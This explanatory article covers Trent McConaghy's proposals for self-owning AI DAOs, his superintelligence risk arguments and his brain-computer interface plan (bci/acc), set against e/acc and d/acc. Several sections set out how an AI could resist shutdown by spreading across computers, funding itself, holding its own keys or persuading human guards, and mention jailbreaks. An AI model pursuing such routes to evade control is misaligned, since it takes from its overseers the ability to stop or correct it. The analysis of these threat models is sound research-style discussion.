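# Trent McConaghy on AI DAOs, superintelligence risk and merging with machines (bci/acc)

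## Who McConaghy is, and his essays on AI that owns itself

Trent McConaghy is a Canadian AI engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded Ocean Protocol, a project for sharing data over a blockchain. Since 2016 he has argued that AI systems will come to own money and property, that AI far more capable than people (artificial superintelligence, or ASI) may have no regard for human interests, and that people should connect their brains to computers to keep pace with it. His background is in chip design. After some undergraduate AI research for Canada's defence department, he began work in 1998 on ADA, a start-up that explored machine creativity and applied it to circuits. Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, bought ADA in 2004. His doctorate at KU Leuven in Belgium was on programs that invent new circuits using what engineers already know. His second company, Solido, used AI to cope with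 random differences between manufactured chips, which get worse as transistors shrink. Siemens bought Solido in 2017, according to AI Commons' profile *Trent McConaghy*. Solido's product has played a part in most modern chip designs, according to XPRIZE's profile *Trent McConaghy*.

By then he had moved to blockchains. In 2013 he helped start ascribe, which let artists register digital works on the Bitcoin blockchain and sell numbered editions of them. The same team created BigchainDB, a database with some properties of a blockchain, in 2015 and Ocean Protocol in 2017. According to XPRIZE, his long-term goal is to make sure humanity keeps a role in an increasingly autonomous world.

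Alongside his work on the companies, McConaghy published two pieces in 2016 that introduced the "AI DAO", an AI that owns itself. In the same year he published *The AI Existential Threat*, about the danger from superintelligence, and *The Bandwidth++ Scenario*, which proposes brain-computer interfaces as the solution. *Nature 2.0* (2018) took a hopeful view of the AI DAO. *bci/acc* (January 2024) returned to brain interfaces and called for a rush to bring them to the mass market. The later arguments rely on the AI DAO because it is McConaghy's main reason for thinking that people could not simply unplug a dangerous AI.

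### Blockchains, smart contracts and DAOs

A blockchain is a record shared by many computers. Each computer holds a copy and checks new entries against the same rules, so no single party can alter the record or switch it off. Bitcoin's record mostly lists payments. Ethereum, a blockchain that opened in 2015, also runs programs. DuPont (2017) explains in *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* that Ethereum's miners (the operators who added new entries) executed code as well as authenticating transactions.

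Such a program is called a smart contract. It sits on the blockchain, holds money and moves it according to the rules in its code. A simple one might hold a deposit until a certain date and then pay it to one of two people. The payment needs no one's approval, and nobody can block it unless the program gives them a way to.

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, uses smart contracts to manage its funds and decisions. Some writers count Bitcoin as the first, according to the scholarly entry *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, but the term now means an organization built from contracts on an existing blockchain. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, compares most DAOs to public companies. Members hold tokens and vote on proposals in proportion to their holdings, and code counts the votes and carries out the result. The idea became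 famous through The DAO, a venture fund on Ethereum designed by people at a small company called Slock.it, which raised about $150 million for the fund in 2016.

### What AI and a DAO would give each other

In a DAO of this kind, code moves the money, but people still decide where it goes. An AI program can make decisions, but it owns nothing, and somebody else pays for the computer it runs on. *The Future of DAOs is Powered by AI*, by the DAO software maker Aragon, quotes McConaghy as saying that each supplies the other's "missing link". He argues that combining them gives the AI resources and the DAO the power to decide.

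The two essays excerpted in *AI DAOs Part I II* define an AI DAO as either a DAO that uses AI or AI that runs on decentralized computers. A DAO whose members use a chatbot to draft proposals meets the first definition, but it would be easy to stop. Only the second definition comes close to the system McConaghy finds remarkable, one that can earn money, use it to earn more, and keep running whether or not people want it to. He expected "the first AI billionaire" to come from such a system. Arthur Hayes, a founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, later made a similar forecast about AIs and DAOs in an essay for the exchange.

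The claim that nobody could turn such a system off rests on three points. The program runs on many computers, so losing any one of them does not matter. It pays its own costs, so no one can cut off its funds. And no person holds a special key to it. McConaghy qualifies the last point in the slides *bci/acc*, where he says every contract is sovereign "if no governance", meaning if its makers left no one with the power to change it. Many real contracts leave someone with that power so that they can fix bugs.

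### Three designs and three routes

McConaghy describes three places to put the AI in a DAO. In the simplest design, it goes at the edges of the contract, so the DAO's rules stay the same and token holders hand their votes to software. The crudest voter he proposes says yes to everything. A slightly better one votes at random, using random numbers drawn from earlier blocks of the chain. The next is a linear classifier, which represents a proposal as a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and votes yes if the total passes a threshold. A more sophisticated voter is a deep neural network that takes in new information, updates its own state and decides again.

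Bots would help DAOs reach a quorum, the minimum turnout many of them need, because bots would always vote and busy token holders don't. In the passages that Aragon quotes, McConaghy says that if all the holders in The DAO turned their votes over to bots, AI would be managing $150 million "that you can't turn off". That is true only if the holders give up their tokens for good, because a holder who lends a vote to a bot can take it back.

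With AI at the centre of the contract, the software controls the treasury. In Aragon's cautious version, the members let an AI trade up to a set dollar value, vote on any larger trade, and can revoke the permission at any time. McConaghy's remaining design is a swarm, in which many simple agents produce complex behaviour, as ants do. In Aragon's example, one agent checks prices, another swaps currencies, a third looks for good returns and a fourth writes proposals, and together they might manage a fund that none of them could manage alone.

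There are also three routes to an AI DAO. People can start with a DAO and add AI, as with the voting bots. They can start with an AI and give it a DAO's wallet and contracts. Or they can take an existing online software service, automate the work its staff still do, and move it onto decentralized computers until no company runs it. McConaghy's later slides, *Towards Sovereign General Intelligences*, illustrate the second route with Predictoor, an Ocean project in which bots stake money on price forecasts. At present people own the bots and keep the winnings. The next step is to move each bot's program into a smart contract, and the last is to remove the owner so that the bot keeps the money.

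### The ArtDAO

The best-developed example in *AI DAOs Part I II* is an artist, which is natural enough for someone who had just spent three years on ascribe. The ArtDAO works in a loop:

1. It runs an image-making program, such as a neural network, to produce a new picture.
2. It registers the picture on a blockchain with a time stamp, as evidence of where the work came from.
3. It creates a limited number of editions, as a printmaker would.
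4. It offers them on a marketplace, which could be an ordinary company's site or a decentralized one.
5. It sells them. The buyer's cryptocurrency goes to the ArtDAO, and the rights to display and resell the edition go to the buyer.
6. It starts again, richer than before.

McConaghy saw that the ArtDAO could not hold a copyright because it is not a person, and that it was unclear how a government would tax it, since it keeps its income and pays no human being. He thought the lost tax revenue might push governments to recognize AIs as persons who can own copyrights and pay tax. The loop would also work for logos, music, 3D designs or films.

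He also saw a technical problem in the first step, because making pictures directly on Ethereum would be expensive. He suggested running the image program on Amazon's rented computers or through a decentralized computing market such as Golem. The choice matters because Amazon could close the program's account, which would stop the artist from working even though the money would be safe on the blockchain.

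A second recipe is meant to address this. The ArtDAO raises money by selling tokens and then chooses its image program by futarchy, or government by prediction market. Traders bet on how much the DAO would earn in two months under each proposed program, and the DAO picks the one with the highest forecast. Outsiders then run the program for a reward, and a scheme called TrueBit checks whether they did the computation correctly. The ArtDAO no longer needs any single supplier, but it does need traders and paid contractors who find the work worthwhile. If its money runs out, it "dies" until someone funds it again.

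### Nature 2.0: cars, rivers and a basic income

Two years later McConaghy extended the scheme from pictures to physical things. His slides cover self-owning cars and trucks, then roads, wind farms and power grids, and then rivers, lakes and forests. Fairhead's *Web3 notes* (2018) records the steps from a session on the subject: a car first drives itself, then owns itself, and then needs a new form of legal personhood. The profits go to a "UBI chain", a blockchain that pays everyone a universal basic income. Certain Everything's *Sovereign Nature*, about a project that took up the idea, also describes ownerless systems that pay their profits into a basic income.

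Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a self-owning taxi takes $3,000 a month in fares and spends $1,800 on energy, repairs, cleaning and insurance. If a new car costs $36,000 and lasts six years, the taxi must also save $500 a month to replace itself, which leaves $700 for the basic income. A city with 100,000 such taxis would collect $70 million a month, or $17.50 for each of its four million residents. To pay everybody $1,000 a month, the city would need about 1.4 taxis per resident, each earning this much.

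So cars alone cannot bring in enough money, and McConaghy does include roads, grids and much else. Competition is a harder problem. If anyone can set up a self-owning car, the cars will undercut one another until fares barely cover costs, which would help passengers but leave little for the fund. Large profits would last only where something keeps rivals out, as with a road or a power grid, and a city could own those and pay out the proceeds without an AI DAO. Someone also has to buy the first car and will probably want to be repaid.

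Some rivers and forests already have legal rights. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with two human guardians to act for it. With sensors, a wallet and an AI that makes decisions, software could do some of what the guardians do. Fairhead's notes describe the same idea for a farm. Investors buy tokens, the money buys the farm, and an AI model fed by sensors ends up hiring, firing and purchasing. The notes also contain perhaps the best question about the plan: "what happens when the roads want to eat the forests?" Two profit-making systems with no owner can still compete for the same land, and a promise to pay into a basic income does not settle which of them gets it.

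McConaghy has never presented any of this as safe. In his 2016 essays he already raised the possibility that people could not control AI DAOs once they were running, and Aragon quotes a darker forecast from him and his team that "humans own nothing, we're just renting services from AI DAOs". Control could pass to the machines without anyone choosing that outcome, as token holders hand over their votes to save time, a software firm automates its last few jobs, and a city welcomes cheap taxis.

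### What happened when people tried

In June 2016 an attacker found a flaw in The DAO's code. The contract paid out ether, Ethereum's currency, before reducing the recipient's balance, so the attacker's program could withdraw the same balance repeatedly. The attacker drained about 3.6 million ether, close to a third of the fund. The DAO's rules locked the money for several weeks, while Ethereum's developers and users argued over what to do. In July most of them installed new software that moved the ether to a contract from which the original investors could withdraw it. A minority refused on principle and kept using the old record, in which the theft was never reversed, under the name Ethereum Classic.

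This counts against the strong form of "can't be turned off". The code ran as written and no one held a master key, but people overruled it by agreeing to run different software. That was hard to do, and it has not become routine. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a piece of shared code from the company Parity and froze more than 500,000 ether. The ether's owners asked for a similar rescue, and the Ethereum community turned them down. A contract on a large blockchain is therefore very hard to stop, except in an emergency that most of the network's users care about. Whether a dangerous AI could be stopped this way would depend on whether those users saw it as such an emergency, and on how quickly they could agree.

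The contract also only holds the money. On Ethereum every node repeats every step of every program, which makes the record trustworthy but heavy computation impractical. For example, a small language model with a billion parameters needs roughly two billion arithmetic operations to produce one word. If 10,000 nodes each repeated the work, the network would perform 20 trillion operations for that word. Builders therefore run the AI elsewhere. Mafrur (2025) reviewed the leading projects that issue "AI tokens" and found that many depend extensively on computation outside the blockchain and have little intelligence on it. The AI also needs a secret key to spend its money, and an ordinary public blockchain is a bad place to keep a secret, so the key tends to be stored on a server too. Whoever runs that server can usually stop the AI and may be able to take its wallet. Decentralized computing markets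 and tamper-resistant chips could weaken that control, but these parts of McConaghy's design, which matter most for control, are also the least mature.

Botto is the nearest thing to the ArtDAO. Weiss reports that this "autonomous AI artist" has made millions from sales of its work. Steps one to six of the recipe can clearly earn money, and McConaghy deserves credit for seeing that in 2016, when machine-made pictures were a curiosity. But nobody has taken the step that removes the owners. A DAO of people manages Botto, and its token holders vote on which images go to auction and share in the proceeds.

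The self-owning forest has made less progress. The art collective terra0 published its white paper, "Can an Augmented Forest Own and Utilize Itself?", in 2016, so the idea is at least as old as McConaghy's version. In HERE Technologies' description of the plan, surveyors or drones count the trees and a smart contract sells logging licences. The income repays the founders until the forest owns itself, and the surplus buys more land. The company adds that this needs no AI, only self-executing rules. The Elysian's *A self-governing forest by Terra0* still calls it a dream. A blockchain can record that a forest belongs to itself, but land registries and courts, which are not bound by smart contracts, decide who may cut it down.

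Ali Yahya of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote of DAOs in June 2026 that the industry had spent ten years finding out "that direct democracy is a bad idea", though he thinks new founders can reinvent them. Weiss is more doubtful, and points to disputes on the betting site Polymarket, where any holder of a certain token may vote but a few large holders often decide the result. McConaghy meant his bots to fix low turnout and muddled voting, but where a few people hold most of the tokens, those people can also dismiss the bots.

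Agents with wallets have done better. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain* (2026) describes software that transacts on blockchains "without anyone pressing a button". According to *A beginner's guide to daos.fun*, from the crypto site blocmates, a chatbot named Truth Terminal embraced a joke coin that it had not launched, and the coin's total value peaked at $950 million. Imitators followed, some of them trading on behalf of pooled funds. An AI with a wallet can evidently hold money and move markets, but it is not independent as long as a person runs its server.

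McConaghy's more recent argument relies less on DAOs. In a 2024 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*, he reasoned that a superintelligent system could spread itself over many computers before anyone tried to shut it down, and would then be as hard to stop as Bitcoin. The failures of DAOs don't refute this, because his claim is about what a very capable AI could do, not what Ethereum can run. But the comparison with Bitcoin is generous, because Bitcoin's users want it to run and it pays the mining companies that, as Cambridge Judge Business School notes, fill warehouses with specialised computers to keep it going. An AI evading shutdown would also need many expensive chips, and it would have to pay their owners or escape their notice.

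## The case for joining brains to computers

If people could not switch off a superintelligent AI, their future would depend on how it treated them. McConaghy wrote about this problem in his 2016 essay *The AI Existential Threat: Reflections of a Recovering Bio-Narcissist*. His solution was to join brains to computers, but he told The Jim Rutt Show that for years he was reluctant to write about it in public because it sounded wild, and that he played it down when he did. By 2024 AI risk had become a mainstream worry, and he gathered his arguments under the name bci/acc. He also presented them to a group at NASA that deals with existential risk, according to AI-Curious' *The Rise of Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI)* (2024).

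### People as ants

In early 2024 McConaghy expected superintelligence within three to ten years, mainly because of the growth of computing power. He counts 20 petaFLOPS (20 million billion arithmetic operations per second) as "1 person", a unit he took from the engineer George Hotz. The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at the same figure in 1999, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 signals per second. The 200 is doubtful, and if an average connection carries one signal per second, the result is 0.1 petaFLOPS. But an overestimate would help McConaghy's case, because it would mean that machines passed the brain sooner.

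Nvidia's H100 chip manages about one petaFLOPS at the precision common in AI training, so 20 of them perform about as many operations per second as a human brain. McConaghy mentioned that Meta was buying 350,000, enough to match 17,500 brains. This suggests that a lack of hardware will not keep AI below the human level, but a count of operations can't show when somebody will write a program that uses them as well as a brain does.

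McConaghy explains the danger by comparing people with ants. He roughly estimates that people are at least a thousand times smarter than ants, and people do not consult ants about anything. If ants asked people to become as simple as they are, people would refuse. An AI a thousand times smarter than people would have as little reason to listen to them. McConaghy does not claim that the AI would be hostile. He allows that the chance of it respecting human rights might be 10% or 90%, but even 90% leaves a 10% chance that it would not.

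The comparison leaves out that ants did not build people. Engineers choose what an AI trains on and which behaviour they reward, so they have an influence over AI that ants never had over people. The important question is whether that influence would last, and McConaghy goes through the main proposals before offering his own.

### The responses he weighs

The most resigned proposal is to let AI succeed humanity as the next step in evolution, a view McConaghy associates with Google co-founder Larry Page. McConaghy, who has worked on evolutionary algorithms, thinks this could well happen, but he objects that people want a part in the future. He would be content if, a century from now, some minds could trace their origins to human ones. By that standard, a mind with no living cells can count as a human survivor, and his own plan ends with such a mind.

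Other people would keep the AI in a cage and unplug it if it misbehaved. McConaghy thinks it would already have spread across many computers by then. A stronger cage, secured with cryptography, would still need human guards. He cites Kevin Mitnick, a hacker who got into well-protected systems by telephoning employees with invented emergencies. A laboratory could require several people to agree before anyone opens the cage. That would have stopped Mitnick more often, but it would help less against a system that could spend months trying to persuade all of them.

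McConaghy argues against slowing AI development on the grounds that there are "no actual brakes". He says a pause works only if everyone keeps to it, because a single defector could come to dominate the rest, and he doesn't expect the United States or China to take that risk. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, which still exist after decades of disarmament talks. He also suspects that governments would use safety as a pretext for surveillance and control while development continued under their supervision. He adds that a pause would still leave the original problem to solve.

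The nuclear comparison is less discouraging than McConaghy suggests. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because treaties and inspections made them harder to get. He has reason to doubt that a pause will happen, but he also has more reason than most people to want one, since he describes his plan as the slower horse in a race.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) would instead speed everything up and let everyone have powerful AI, so that many systems keep one another in check like the branches of a government. McConaghy likes this approach and regards bci/acc as part of e/acc, but he objects in his slides that it does nothing to stop AI from overtaking people. A million superintelligent systems might prevent any one of them from ruling the others and still treat people as ants.

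The remaining proposals are technical fixes. One is to have an AI solve the problem, and McConaghy replies to it with a picture of a clown's face. His argument is presumably that anyone who can't tell whether an AI is trustworthy can't tell whether its solution is either. That is a serious difficulty, but the idea deserves a fuller reply, because people can often check an answer that they could not have found. OpenAI started a team in 2023 to build an AI that would research the problem.

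McConaghy objects to safeguards that developers add after training because of "endless jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore those safeguards. Users keep finding new ones after developers fix the old ones.

McConaghy looks more favorably on aligning an AI while it grows. He asks whether people can align something 1,000 times smarter than themselves, and answers "Start with 1x." Developers would begin with a system no smarter than they are, correct its faults, and keep correcting it as it improved. Ten doublings would take it from human level to 1,024 times that level, with no single step being very large.

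But the people doing the correcting don't get smarter as the system does. At the first doubling they are judging a system twice as smart as themselves, and at the tenth, one a thousand times smarter. The procedure would have a much better chance of working if the supervisors got smarter too, which McConaghy's own proposal would let them do. His shorter set of slides, *A solarpunk future from today's AI, blockchain, and brain technologies*, presents the proposal without this step in the argument, which weakens the case.

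### A competitive substrate

Human minds run on brain tissue, which has hardly changed in tens of thousands of years, while AI runs on silicon chips, which improve every year. McConaghy wants people to have a "competitive substrate", meaning hardware on which a human mind could keep up with AI. He thinks anything that comes into contact with silicon starts to improve exponentially, an effect he calls "the silicon Midas touch" in the published notes to The Jim Rutt Show. He concludes that the brain has to be connected to silicon too.

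McConaghy considers two routes, uploading and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). Uploading would copy the contents of a brain into a computer, while a BCI would leave the brain in place and connect it to a chip. He would be happy with either, but nobody knows how to upload a brain, and he thinks the science is too far from solved to matter within ten years. Simple BCIs already exist, and he considers the remaining work mostly engineering. He also gives up little by choosing BCIs, because his growth path leads to a mind on silicon anyway.

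McConaghy thinks people whose brains are joined to computers could compete for a while with standalone AI, partly because people would start out owning nearly everything. A new AI would have to earn computers and money, steal them or persuade people to hand them over, while people with co-processors would already have them.

His other reason comes from chip design. His first company began with software that invented analog circuits by itself. Many of the circuits were useless because they broke practical rules that experienced designers knew but the simulator didn't include. The team kept adding rules and eventually found it better to bring the designers back into the process. He says that 10 or 20 engineers can now complete a chip of 20 billion transistors in three months with such tools. This is good evidence that a person and a machine can do better together than the machine alone when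 the person has knowledge the machine lacks, but it gives no reason to expect the advantage to last once the machine has that knowledge too.

### The two jobs of bandwidth

Bandwidth is the amount of information that passes between brain and computer per second. Its more obvious purpose is to let the person make use of the computer. People think faster than they can speak or type, and McConaghy argues that a link as slow as language would hold back both the person and the computer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that somebody takes ten seconds to type a question, the computer takes a thousandth of a second to answer it, and the person takes ten more seconds to read the result. A link ten times faster would cut the total from about 20 seconds to two, while a computer a thousand times faster would make no noticeable difference.

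The other job is control. Chatbot developers use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the chatbot to score well with that program. McConaghy wants the same process to run continuously inside one person. The co-processor would suggest or do something, the link would carry back the brain's reaction, and the co-processor would adjust. A link that could carry more data would allow more detailed corrections.

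For this to work, the chip has to start with little computing power. If it were far more powerful than the person could supervise through the link, it would feel like a separate being and might act like one. McConaghy would therefore match the chip's power to the available bandwidth and raise the two together. He expects the brain to accept the chip as part of the person, much as a cyclist comes to feel the bicycle as an extension of the body.

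Human feedback is also one of the main ways developers build the safeguards that McConaghy dismisses as endlessly breakable. In his version, though, the feedback starts while the system is weak and never stops. His case for safety therefore depends on that early start and on the link keeping pace with the chip.

McConaghy gives conflicting figures on whether bandwidth would keep pace with storage and computing power. In *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he foresees at least 100 times more bandwidth, and at least 100 times more storage and computing power than a brain has. In the solarpunk slides, he gives 1,000 times more bandwidth but a million times more storage and computing power. If bandwidth and computing power start out matched, the slides' figures mean that each bit of correction from the brain would have to govern a thousand times as much computation as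 before, which is close to the situation he wants to avoid.

### From a tenth of a brain to no brain

On The Jim Rutt Show, McConaghy described a co-processor that starts at about 10% of the brain's power, grows to equal it and continues to 1,000 times. If the brain stays at his figure of 20 petaFLOPS, the stages are as follows.

| Silicon compared with the brain | Silicon's computing power (petaFLOPS) | Brain's share of the total |
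|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 91% |
| 50% | 10 | 67% |
| Equal | 20 | 50% |
| 10 times | 200 | 9% |
| 100 times | 2,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 20,000 | 0.1% |

In the last row of the table, the person is old and close to death. McConaghy puts the age at 90 in that interview and at 94 in *The Rise of Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI)*. The body is failing, but the silicon works perfectly and now does 99.9% of the computing. So the person disconnects the brain, which McConaghy compares to trimming a fingernail, and carries on as a mind running on silicon alone.

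The path is attractive because nobody has to make a frightening leap. Each upgrade modestly improves a device the person already trusts, and the person can stop at any stage. But the share of computation done in silicon does not measure how much of the person has moved there. If experience depends on the living brain, then disconnecting the brain kills the person, even if it was doing only the last 0.1% of the computation, and leaves a very good imitation. Asking the silicon would not settle the matter because, as McConaghy points out, it would claim to be the same person either way. He accepts that the philosophical questions are open and leaves the choice to each individual.

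The path is also long. To go from 10% to 1,000 times, the silicon's power must grow 10,000-fold, which takes a little over 13 doublings. McConaghy puts the doubling time under Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, at 18 months to two years. If a device of constant size and price improved at that rate, someone who started in 2030 would reach the last row between 2050 and 2057. Renting more chips would be quicker, but 20,000 petaFLOPS would take about 20,000 H100s, which draw some 14 megawatts. A co-processor of that size would have to be in a data centre, probably owned by someone else.

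McConaghy wants more than survival from merging with computers. Foresight Institute's *A Solarpunk Vision from AI, Web3 & BCI* summarizes a talk in which he proposed reshaping the cosmos as a human goal. By his figures, a spacecraft at Voyager's speed would take 73,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star beyond the sun, while light takes 4.3 years. A mind on silicon could make the trip as a signal, but a slower craft would first have to deliver a receiver.

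### Implants first or customers first

Before most people can have a high-bandwidth BCI, engineers have to make it work, regulators have to approve it, and healthy people have to want it. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, is working on these in that order. It built a device, got permission to test it in people, put the first one in a patient in early 2024, and is concentrating on medical uses before it turns to healthy people.

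McConaghy would rather a company start by selling a device that sits outside the skull, which regulators treat far more lightly than implants, and that does something millions of people want. Users would then ask for faster versions. Eventually the only way to provide them would be to go inside the head, with implants or with optogenetics, which genetically alters neurons so that light can control them. By then the public would be used to the idea and would press regulators to allow it.

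He suggests several products that might start this off:

- Silent messaging. The user composes a text by eye movement, brain signals or tiny movements of the throat, and the reply appears as subtitles on a pair of glasses. With a chatbot at the other end, it becomes a private adviser.
- Searchable memory. A camera in the glasses records the day. The user calls up a moment by looking or thinking, and can send it to a friend.
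- Conversation in pictures. The user imagines a scene, sensors pick up a rough version from the visual part of the brain, and an AI turns it into a proper image. The friend replies with another.

McConaghy hopes that sharing brain signals would grow into a new kind of language. Telegraph operators became so fluent in Morse code that they heard it as speech, and he thinks people who received one another's brain signals alongside ordinary text might learn to read those signals too.

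McConaghy has tried these devices since the 1990s, when he played a skiing game through a sensor on his finger and was impressed to hit about 70% of the poles. He kept buying new ones over the following years but says he never found a signal good enough to build a company on. He also cited Stephen Hawking as a precedent, mistakenly telling Rutt that Hawking wrote by EEG, which measures electrical activity through the scalp. Hawking used a sensor that detected movements of his cheek.

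The mistake reveals a weakness in the plan, because silent messaging and searchable memory don't need a brain signal if eye movements or throat twitches are enough. All three products also send information back through a screen, so people might love them, keep upgrading their glasses and never want an implant. The picture conversations are the most likely to create demand for implants, because nobody can convey an imagined scene with eye movements.

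McConaghy also expects pressure from healthy users, who would see patients with medical implants doing things they themselves could not, and from governments beginning to worry about AI. If Western governments still refused, he thinks "hungry smaller nations" would allow the implants first. Foresight Institute's *From Starships to Tokens* reports that he has also called for special zones for BCI research and for "jurisdictional arbitrage", meaning doing the work wherever the law permits it.

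McConaghy complains that existing regulators are bike-shedding, a term from a story about a committee that approves a nuclear reactor in minutes and then argues at length over a bicycle shed. His slide shows 95% of the attention going to whether a device is safe for patients with one particular ailment, and 5% to the existential risk to humanity. The percentages are rhetorical, but medical regulators do lack a procedure for counting a small reduction in extinction risk as a benefit. To count it, they would need evidence that implants reduce that risk, which a trial on patients with paralysis could not provide.

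### "Not your keys, not your thoughts"

McConaghy considers privacy the biggest obstacle to mass adoption of implants. Today a person can be almost certain that nobody is listening to their thoughts. A BCI would record brain signals and pass them through several layers of hardware and software, and a government, a technology company, a criminal or a jealous partner might get hold of them at any layer. He calls the freedom that people would lose "cognitive liberty".

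McConaghy's answer is "Not your keys, not your thoughts", adapted from a saying among Bitcoin owners. Someone who keeps their coins at an exchange depends on the exchange to give them back, while someone who holds the secret key can spend them without asking anybody. Similarly, users would hold the keys to their own brain recordings, which would be kept on decentralized storage, and companies would need the user's permission to use them.

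This would protect recordings in storage, but the device has to read the signals before it can encrypt them, so a dishonest manufacturer could copy them first. A court might also order the user to hand over the key. McConaghy told Rutt that decentralized technology was one part of an answer, that nobody had a complete one, and that people had barely begun to look. The problem would also get harder along his growth path, because a co-processor in a rented data centre has to process the user's thoughts as well as store them.

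In the slides, McConaghy applies the principle to the whole mind once it runs on silicon alone. He wants all of it "on-chain", meaning on a blockchain, so that no one else can control it. People would then have the same protection against being unplugged that he attributes to AI. He calls all such minds Sovereign General Intelligences, whether they began as people, AI or a mixture.

### What has changed since 2016

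The core of McConaghy's argument predates his 2024 essay, which he describes as an expansion of ideas he had held for up to ten years. The title *The Bandwidth++ Scenario* already centres on the link between brain and computer. By 2024 he could use e/acc as a framework and point to products on sale, such as Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks the wearer's eyes.

His claims then became bolder, at least as they were advertised. Early in 2024 he hoped that people would have a fighting chance and called the outcome an open question. CoinDesk's *Humanity's Only Hope*, the announcement of his talk at the 2025 Consensus conference, presents BCIs as people's only hope and adds that they "must leverage blockchain". The organizers may have chosen this wording to attract attendees. If the wording is his, it goes well beyond what he told Rutt, because it makes blockchain a requirement rather than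 a partial and barely explored answer to surveillance.

In August 2025 he made the case again in a two-hour interview on the podcast Audio Tokens. According to AI Podcast Picks' *Decentralised compute and merging with AI*, he argued there that merging is "a plausible path for avoiding AI takeover". This claim is more modest than the conference title and easier to defend.

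## Other crypto and accelerationist answers to AI risk

McConaghy took the "acc" in bci/acc from effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that spread quickly among technologists in 2023. Its founders share his dislike of slowing down, and several crypto entrepreneurs share his interest in AI that runs on blockchains. Others also want to enhance human brains but would enhance different people first. They all disagree with him, and with one another, about what would keep AI from taking control.

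### Effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted online as Beff Jezos, and a pseudonymous co-author called bayeslord set out the e/acc view in a 2022 essay, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to organize itself into forms that capture more energy and give it off as heat, and that life, intelligence and markets are all products of this tendency. In their view, civilizations that grow and get smarter follow this tendency and outcompete those that hold back. They express no special loyalty to biological life. McConaghy's path also ends with minds on silicon, but he wants some of those minds to descend from people.

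The investor Marc Andreessen made a more practical case for speed in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), arguing that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Accelerationists also worry that governments and a few large companies will use safety rules to keep powerful AI for themselves. They would rather spread it so widely that nobody can dominate.

McConaghy finds this plausible partly because of blockchains. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said they balance power among thousands of nodes, and he considers them an even better example of this than the three branches of the American government. But nodes check one another by repeating a calculation whose correct answer the rules determine, and the people who run a government have to live under its laws. Rival superintelligent systems would have neither constraint. Even if they kept one another in check, they might still harm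 humans, just as the European powers checked one another in the late nineteenth century while colonizing most of Africa.

McConaghy places bci/acc within e/acc even though he admits in his slides that e/acc would not stop AI from overtaking people. He seems to mean that he shares the movement's optimism and its preference for building things, and that e/acc is open to brain interfaces even if it hasn't emphasized them. That position is consistent, but speeding everything up does not help his plan much. If superintelligence is ten years away and a good enough brain interface is twenty, doubling the speed of work on both brings AI in five years and the interface in ten, which is still too late. The order changes only if interfaces speed up more than AI does. So bci/acc depends on choosing which technologies to accelerate, an idea that belongs more to Vitalik Buterin than to Verdon.

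### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, introduced d/acc in his essay *My techno-optimism* in November 2023. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He agrees with e/acc that technology has mostly been good and that delay is harmful, but he doesn't trust the market alone to pick the right technologies. He favours those that make it easier to defend than to attack. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its people govern themselves without a powerful protector. Modern equivalents include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and better tools for checking claims online. Blockchains and related cryptography help by letting people verify things without trusting a central authority.

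Buterin doubts that such defences would be enough against superintelligence. He argues that unless a world government watches everybody with a laptop, somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and that people using hand-held tools could not compete with it. He therefore sees BCIs as a later stage of the same approach. They would cut the time it takes a person and a computer to exchange information from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain might follow, and then uploading, which he calls the ultimate physical defence because a mind with backups is hard to kill. He also thinks that keeping human judgment in every decision would give people less reason to hand the planning to an AI.

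This is very close to McConaghy's conclusion, and Buterin published it two months before *bci/acc*, though McConaghy had made his own proposal in 2016. The main difference is that Buterin sees BCIs as a late stage of a broad programme of defence, while McConaghy wants a rush to build them now.

They also disagree about slowing AI down. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin proposed making people who use, deploy or develop AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Chips for large-scale AI would need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not quietly let one country's machines run and stop another's. The chips could also require proof that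 the signatures had been published on a blockchain.

McConaghy objects to any pause that one defector can spoil, and a country that makes its own chips could leave out the lock, but few countries can make them. He told Rutt that the AI industry was short of chips because everyone had been relying on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. That dependence makes a brake on hardware more realistic than he allows. An extra two years would also greatly help a plan that, by his estimate in early 2024, had three to ten years to succeed.

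### Hayes on AIs that states cannot punish

Arthur Hayes, the BitMEX founder, is more interested in how an AI would do business than in how people would survive it. In BitMEX's *Moai* he argues that companies work because the state will punish people who break contracts. In his view, no state could punish an AI that had copied itself onto computers in many countries, so the AI would have no reason to obey the law and investors could not sue it successfully. Hayes concludes that they would fund only AIs organized as DAOs, whose smart contracts pay investors automatically.

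His example is PoetAI, a program that sells poems. It issues tokens, keeps 80% of them and sells the other 20%. Token holders receive 75% of the profits, so outside investors get 15%. Changing the terms requires 95% of the votes. PoetAI has 80% and needs another 15%, so outsiders can block a change if they control more than a quarter of the tokens it sold. If PoetAI borrows money and misses a payment, a contract transfers some of PoetAI's tokens to the lenders.

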